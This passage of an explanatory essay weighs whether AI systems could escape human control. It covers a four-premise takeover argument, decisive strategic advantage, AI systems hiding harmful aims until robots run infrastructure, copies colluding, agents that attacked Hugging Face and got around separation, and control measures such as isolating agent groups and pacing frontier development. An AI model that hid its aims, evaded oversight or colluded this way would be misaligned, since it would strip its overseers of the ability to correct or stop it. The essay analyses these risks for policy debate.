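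Now suppose that from next year the AI systems will have the 80% chance. They could then get 70 a year by fighting, so they would leave people at most 30. Even if people received the full 100 in the first year, a deal would give them at most 100 + 9 × 30 = 370 over ten years, compared with an expected 700 from fighting now. The AI systems could promise to keep paying people 70 a year, but nobody could make them keep that promise.

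Courts normally solve this problem between citizens because the state is stronger than either party. Contract rights for AI systems would therefore protect people only as long as AI systems couldn't overpower or control the courts. Property rights could speed up the shift in power. Sotala notes that copied workers could be poor individually and still control a lot of wealth as a group. If they could own what they earned and spend it on more copies, people's share of property might shrink quickly.

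Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two parties might trust a "treaty bot", an AI system built to enforce their agreement. To reduce the risk of hidden flaws, they could build it together, or the less skilled party could design it and the more skilled one inspect it. But the less skilled party must be able to build a good enough system, and people who needed protection from much more capable AI systems might not be able to. Bostrom and Shulman also expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, because each side may still threaten to walk away to get a larger share.

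AI systems have at least as much reason to doubt people's promises as people have to doubt theirs. Bostrom and Shulman propose storing copies of early systems so that a later society can compensate them for restrictions that safety required. A stored system can't do anything if that society breaks the promise. It is also unclear who the promise is made to when an instance exists for only an hour. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person remains bound by a promise made years ago.

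### Ownership, law and competition

People who lose bargaining power as workers can keep some of it as owners. In Hanson's model, human incomes can rise rapidly while wages collapse, if people keep a constant share of capital. In the earlier example, the workers' pay fell from 50 to 10 and the employer got 90. If the workers also owned 20% of the firm, they would receive another 18. If they owned 45%, they would receive 50.5 in total, slightly more than their original pay. Most households own too little for this to work without a deliberate change, such as creating a public fund, similar to Norway's, to invest in AI companies and computers.

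Who owns the computers also affects political power. A government can tax or shut down data centres on its own territory, but may have little influence over a foreign supplier that its hospitals and army depend on. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society share control of any autonomous security forces, so that no single leader can use them against the rest of society.

Law can improve people's fallback directly. If unemployment benefits would give the workers 10 without a deal, Nash's formula gives them 15 instead of 10. Laws can also reserve some work for people, such as judging criminal cases, though this makes services slower or more expensive. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws depend on the people who make and enforce them, who may come to rely on AI companies for money and advice.

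Competition between AI suppliers makes AI cheaper, which benefits everyone as a customer but hurts the people AI competes with. Suppose AI workers could produce the whole 100, and competing suppliers rent them out for 20. The employer's fallback is then 80, as before. A single supplier that charged 60 would reduce the fallback to 40, so the employer would get 70 and the human workers 30. A monopoly would therefore protect some wages for a while, but it would also collect 60 from every employer that used its systems, and it could threaten to cut off any company or government that displeased it.

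Having several suppliers makes that threat much weaker, because customers can switch. Models with published weights weaken it further, since customers can keep running them whatever the developer decides. Competition pushes firms and states to replace people, but rules that apply to all competitors, such as a common tax on AI profits, would reduce that pressure. Such rules are easier to pass while governments still depend on the votes, taxes and work of the people they would protect.

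## Would these advantages let AI systems escape human control?

Bargaining protects people only while the other side can't simply take what it wants. Some researchers expect AI systems to become able to do that, partly because of their speed and scale.

### What control means

Chin and colleagues define **control** as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but wouldn't come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, or the result of an honest lottery, because nobody can reliably bring about a chosen result. Giving orders to a machine is only a means to control in this sense, and may not be enough to achieve it.

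People can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI can no longer reliably establish the truth. Chin and colleagues' list of ways control fails includes too little time to react and too many small disturbances at once, so speed and scale can each do damage even if no AI system has harmful aims.

Most warnings about AI are narrower and concern whether people will still be able to direct, correct or stop AI systems. People could lose this ability through what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, by handing over one decision after another until they can't take them back. AI systems could also act against people and prevent them from stepping in, though more has to go wrong for that to happen.

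### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI systems could take control by acting against people needs roughly these premises:

1. Some AI systems have aims whose pursuit would seriously harm people.
2. Enough of them share those aims to act together.
3. Together they have advantages that people who use other AI systems lack.
4. They can get the resources they need before people respond.

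| Premise | Does it concern speed or scale? |
|---|---|
| 1. Harmful aims | No. One slow system could have them, and a million fast ones might not |
| 2. Shared aims | Partly. Copying puts the same flaw in every copy, but instructions and rewards can still divide them |
| 3. Advantages over people with AI | Mostly, though it also depends on who has the best models |
| 4. Resources in time | Partly. Speed leaves people less time, but many of the resources are physical |

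If each premise has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of estimate the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people tend to underestimate how much the truth of one premise raises the probability of the next, and that splitting an argument into enough steps makes almost anything look unlikely. For instance, a system able to hide harmful aims from its developers is probably also good at finding resources. The premises are more useful for finding where people disagree than for calculating a probability.

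Some people who build these systems have lent the first premise some support. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a fanatically devoted collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could take over much of the internet's computing and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

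That would be a catastrophe, but not necessarily a permanent loss of control, since people could rebuild their networks afterwards. The agents in July also caused harm only as a by-product of trying to find out how a test was scored. This isn't very reassuring, because most people who accept the first premise expect harm to come about as a by-product.

### Advantages of the right kind

The legal philosopher John Danaher examined Sotala's list of advantages in a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He calls the claim that AI systems would have decisive advantages over people the **decisive advantage thesis**, and shows how it supports a "doomsday" argument. The argument is that doom is likely if something vastly more powerful than people has goals that undermine theirs, and that any AI beyond the human level is likely to have both that power and such goals,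 so doom is likely if anyone builds one. The thesis supports only the claim about power. Without it, Danaher says, an unfriendly AI would be no more worrying than unfriendly people.

Danaher thought Sotala had made a reasonably powerful case, but added that the advantages must be "of the right kind", meaning that they could lead to a doomsday scenario. Reading a novel in five seconds is an enormous advantage over a person, but it doesn't enable an AI system to keep a power station running. Danaher also wondered whether perfect cooperation was so straightforward, since even ants don't cooperate perfectly and self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine.

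Bostrom uses the term **decisive strategic advantage** for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether the leading project gets one depends on how far ahead it is and how fast the field is advancing. If ability grows by a factor of g every month, a project m months ahead is g^m times as capable as its nearest rival.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). At that rate, a developer three months ahead of a rival has 1.8 times as much effective computing power. If AI systems sped up AI research until tenfold growth took only a month, the same lead would mean 1,000 times as much. A three-month lead is realistic, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an essay by Amodei quoted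 in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The third premise therefore depends heavily on how much AI accelerates its own development. The twofold speedup that METR found at Anthropic is far less than a decisive lead would require, but it will probably increase.

### Why some expect people to lose

Hinton argues that an agent which can set its own subgoals will soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. He adds that it wouldn't need to be able to act directly if it could persuade people to act for it.

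In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case that a superintelligence would escape human control. Developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, so the aims that result may only resemble the ones they wanted. In the same way, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people later invented sweeteners that contain none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with almost any such aims could use the matter and energy that people live on, and would have a reason to stop people from building a rival. They don't claim to know how it would win, just as a beginner playing the best chess program can predict the result but not the moves.

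They also think people would get only one try at controlling such a system. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but a method that controls weak systems may fail on the first system strong enough to win, and nobody would be left to correct the method. In this version of the argument, speed and copying add to the danger, but the system would win even without them by finding better strategies.

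The chess comparison depends on both sides starting with the same pieces. An average player with enough extra pieces would beat the best program. People start with control of the power stations, factories, armies and law, and much of the dispute is therefore about whether they would keep that control.

### Data centres, power and chips

AI models need hardware to run, and people own it. Sotala compares hardware to food and medicine because it limits how many digital minds there can be. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, so a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 1% of it. The largest models run in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories with long supply chains. AI systems that got rid of people now would soon lose these supplies and stop working.

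Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system able to work this out would wait, remaining useful until robots could run the power stations and factories. People would build those robots because it was profitable. By then, hospitals and banks might depend on the same data centres as the AI, so shutting down the data centres would hurt people too. The hardware needed for a given ability is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

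Waiting is risky for the AI system, however. If its developers had a 20% chance each year of replacing it or discovering its aims, it would have a 33% chance of lasting five years and 11% of lasting ten. A system that waits for robots also gives up most of the benefit of thinking fast. The fourth premise then becomes that AI systems could hide their aims for years, rather than that they would act before people could respond. People who accept the argument think they could, because a model that behaves well for strategic reasons looks the same from outside as one that behaves well sincerely. Research on reading a model's aims from its internal workings could therefore matter more to this dispute than how fast AI systems are.

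### Weaknesses that every copy shares

Copies of a model have the same faults as well as the same aims. Unlike an army facing a human enemy, a developer that holds the model's weights can run exact copies in isolation, try thousands of ways of detecting or stopping them, and then use the successful methods against every copy.

A capable enough system might notice that it was being tested and behave differently. It might also find its own weaknesses before human defenders do and train them away. But copies that retrain themselves in different ways cooperate less easily, and copies that all retrain in the same way still share any remaining weaknesses. Defenders who use the same model have a similar problem, because it may share the faults and aims of the copies they are trying to stop.

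### Rival AI systems

People who doubt the third premise often point out that there would be many powerful AI systems, not just one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

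If five companies each have a leading model, and each model independently has a 20% chance of having harmful aims, the chance that at least one has them is 67% and the chance that all five do is 0.03%. Having five developers is therefore more dangerous than having one if a single bad system is enough to take control, but much safer if the good systems can stop the bad ones.

The models' aims are unlikely to be fully independent, since the companies use similar training methods and text. If the aims were perfectly correlated, there would be a 20% chance that all five models were bad, and having several would protect nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect superintelligent systems with different aims to prefer making a deal with one another to fighting, and expect people to be left out of the deal. Defenders of a balance can reply that AI systems would have the same trouble committing to a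 deal as people and states do. Each system would also gain by revealing a conspiracy to its owners if they rewarded it for doing so.

Both sides leave out how hard attack is compared with defence, which varies by field. A defender of a computer network may have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs to find only one. Taking over a country and then running it is much harder than damaging it.

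### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that capability, meaning what a system can do in a test, isn't the same as power, the ability to change the world. Power also takes money, access and permission. They would concentrate on keeping AI systems from acquiring it, through measures such as access limits, audits and automatic cut-offs. They also expect firms to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work.

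In 2012, Sotala similarly distinguished intelligence from "optimization power", which includes an agent's allies and resources. He saw the danger as digital minds having more optimization power than humanity does. Genewein and colleagues also caution that a superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent, and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

People on the other side answer that capability leads to power. Humans started without claws, factories or money, and came to dominate stronger animals by thinking and cooperating. People are also already giving AI systems power by connecting agents to e-mail accounts, company software and payments. Those who hold this view don't think a period of good behaviour shows that a system is safe, because a system with harmful aims would have good reason to behave well until it had enough power.

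Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem to address during development and after release. That is plausible while models are weak enough for developers to catch them deceiving, but less so for a system much better at deceiving than its developers are at checking. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, have to assume that nobody will catch any of the earlier, clumsier systems and change course. Developers did catch the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the warnings that followed show that such evidence can change minds, though it has not yet led to changes in the law.

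### Limiting how many agents run and what they share

Some measures limit speed and scale regardless of the systems' goals. An operator could limit how many agents run at once, or divide them into groups that can't communicate. A thousand agents have 499,500 possible channels between pairs. In 20 separate groups of 50, they have 24,500, about 5% as many. Ideas, good or bad, then can't spread from one group to another. This separation hinders the work little if the agents answer separate customers, but a lot if they are writing one program.

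The software around the agents has to keep them separate, since agents have already found a way around the separation once. Perfect separation would prevent copies from dividing up a complicated job, which any attempt to take control would presumably involve, but they could still make the same choice for the same reasons.

A government could limit the number of AI instances by limiting chips, but the limit would weaken as software became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues cite, a fixed stock of chips could run 27 times as many equally capable instances after three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the chip limit to stop the number of instances from growing.

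### Pacing the frontier

Other proposals would slow the development of new models to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

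The signatories say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Each company may privately favour a slowdown, but none can act on that until it knows the others do too.

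Amodei rejects a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also thought the first calls for a slowdown, in 2023, made little sense because models then were so simple that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are complex enough to learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

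His November essay proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development overall. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers couldn't use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period.

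How much time this buys depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose it makes AI research s times as fast as the old model does. During a wait of w days, researchers carry on with the old model and get through work that would have taken w/s days with the new one. The next model therefore arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 90-day wait delays progress by 8 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 45 days, and if it makes research ten times as fast, 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect on ordinary progress but causes longer delays as self-improvement speeds up. It also rules out an explosion in which each generation takes half as long as the last, since no model could start helping with its successor until the waiting period ended. But it wouldn't limit what else the new model did in the meantime, and a developer might avoid the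 wait by making many small improvements, each too small to count.

### Objections to pacing

Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used that time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

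The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. He calculates that if Anthropic's models need six more generations to get beyond anyone's control, the 14-day waits would add 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which is about as much as Amodei says he needs. If each new model only doubled the speed of research, the delay would be half as long.

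David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs while makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This is a fair objection to audits if a law extends them to small companies, but it applies less to the waiting period, which would cover only frontier models much more capable than earlier ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. If the companies didn't write it, a law with an independent agency would partly address that concern.

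Altman and Brockman propose a different limit, on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They warn that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so they would want a limit even if the first premise were false. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal is vague about who counts as "people". If the standard includes people who use the latest AI, the limit rises as the systems it is supposed to restrain become more capable.

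Others doubt that anyone will slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa puts the chance at zero and says Elon Musk would never do it. Musk did back the direction of Amodei's first proposal in September, but his support commits him to little until a law requires something. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after his September essay. Those 77 days were long enough for a model to have completed the shorter of his proposed waits and started work on its successor.
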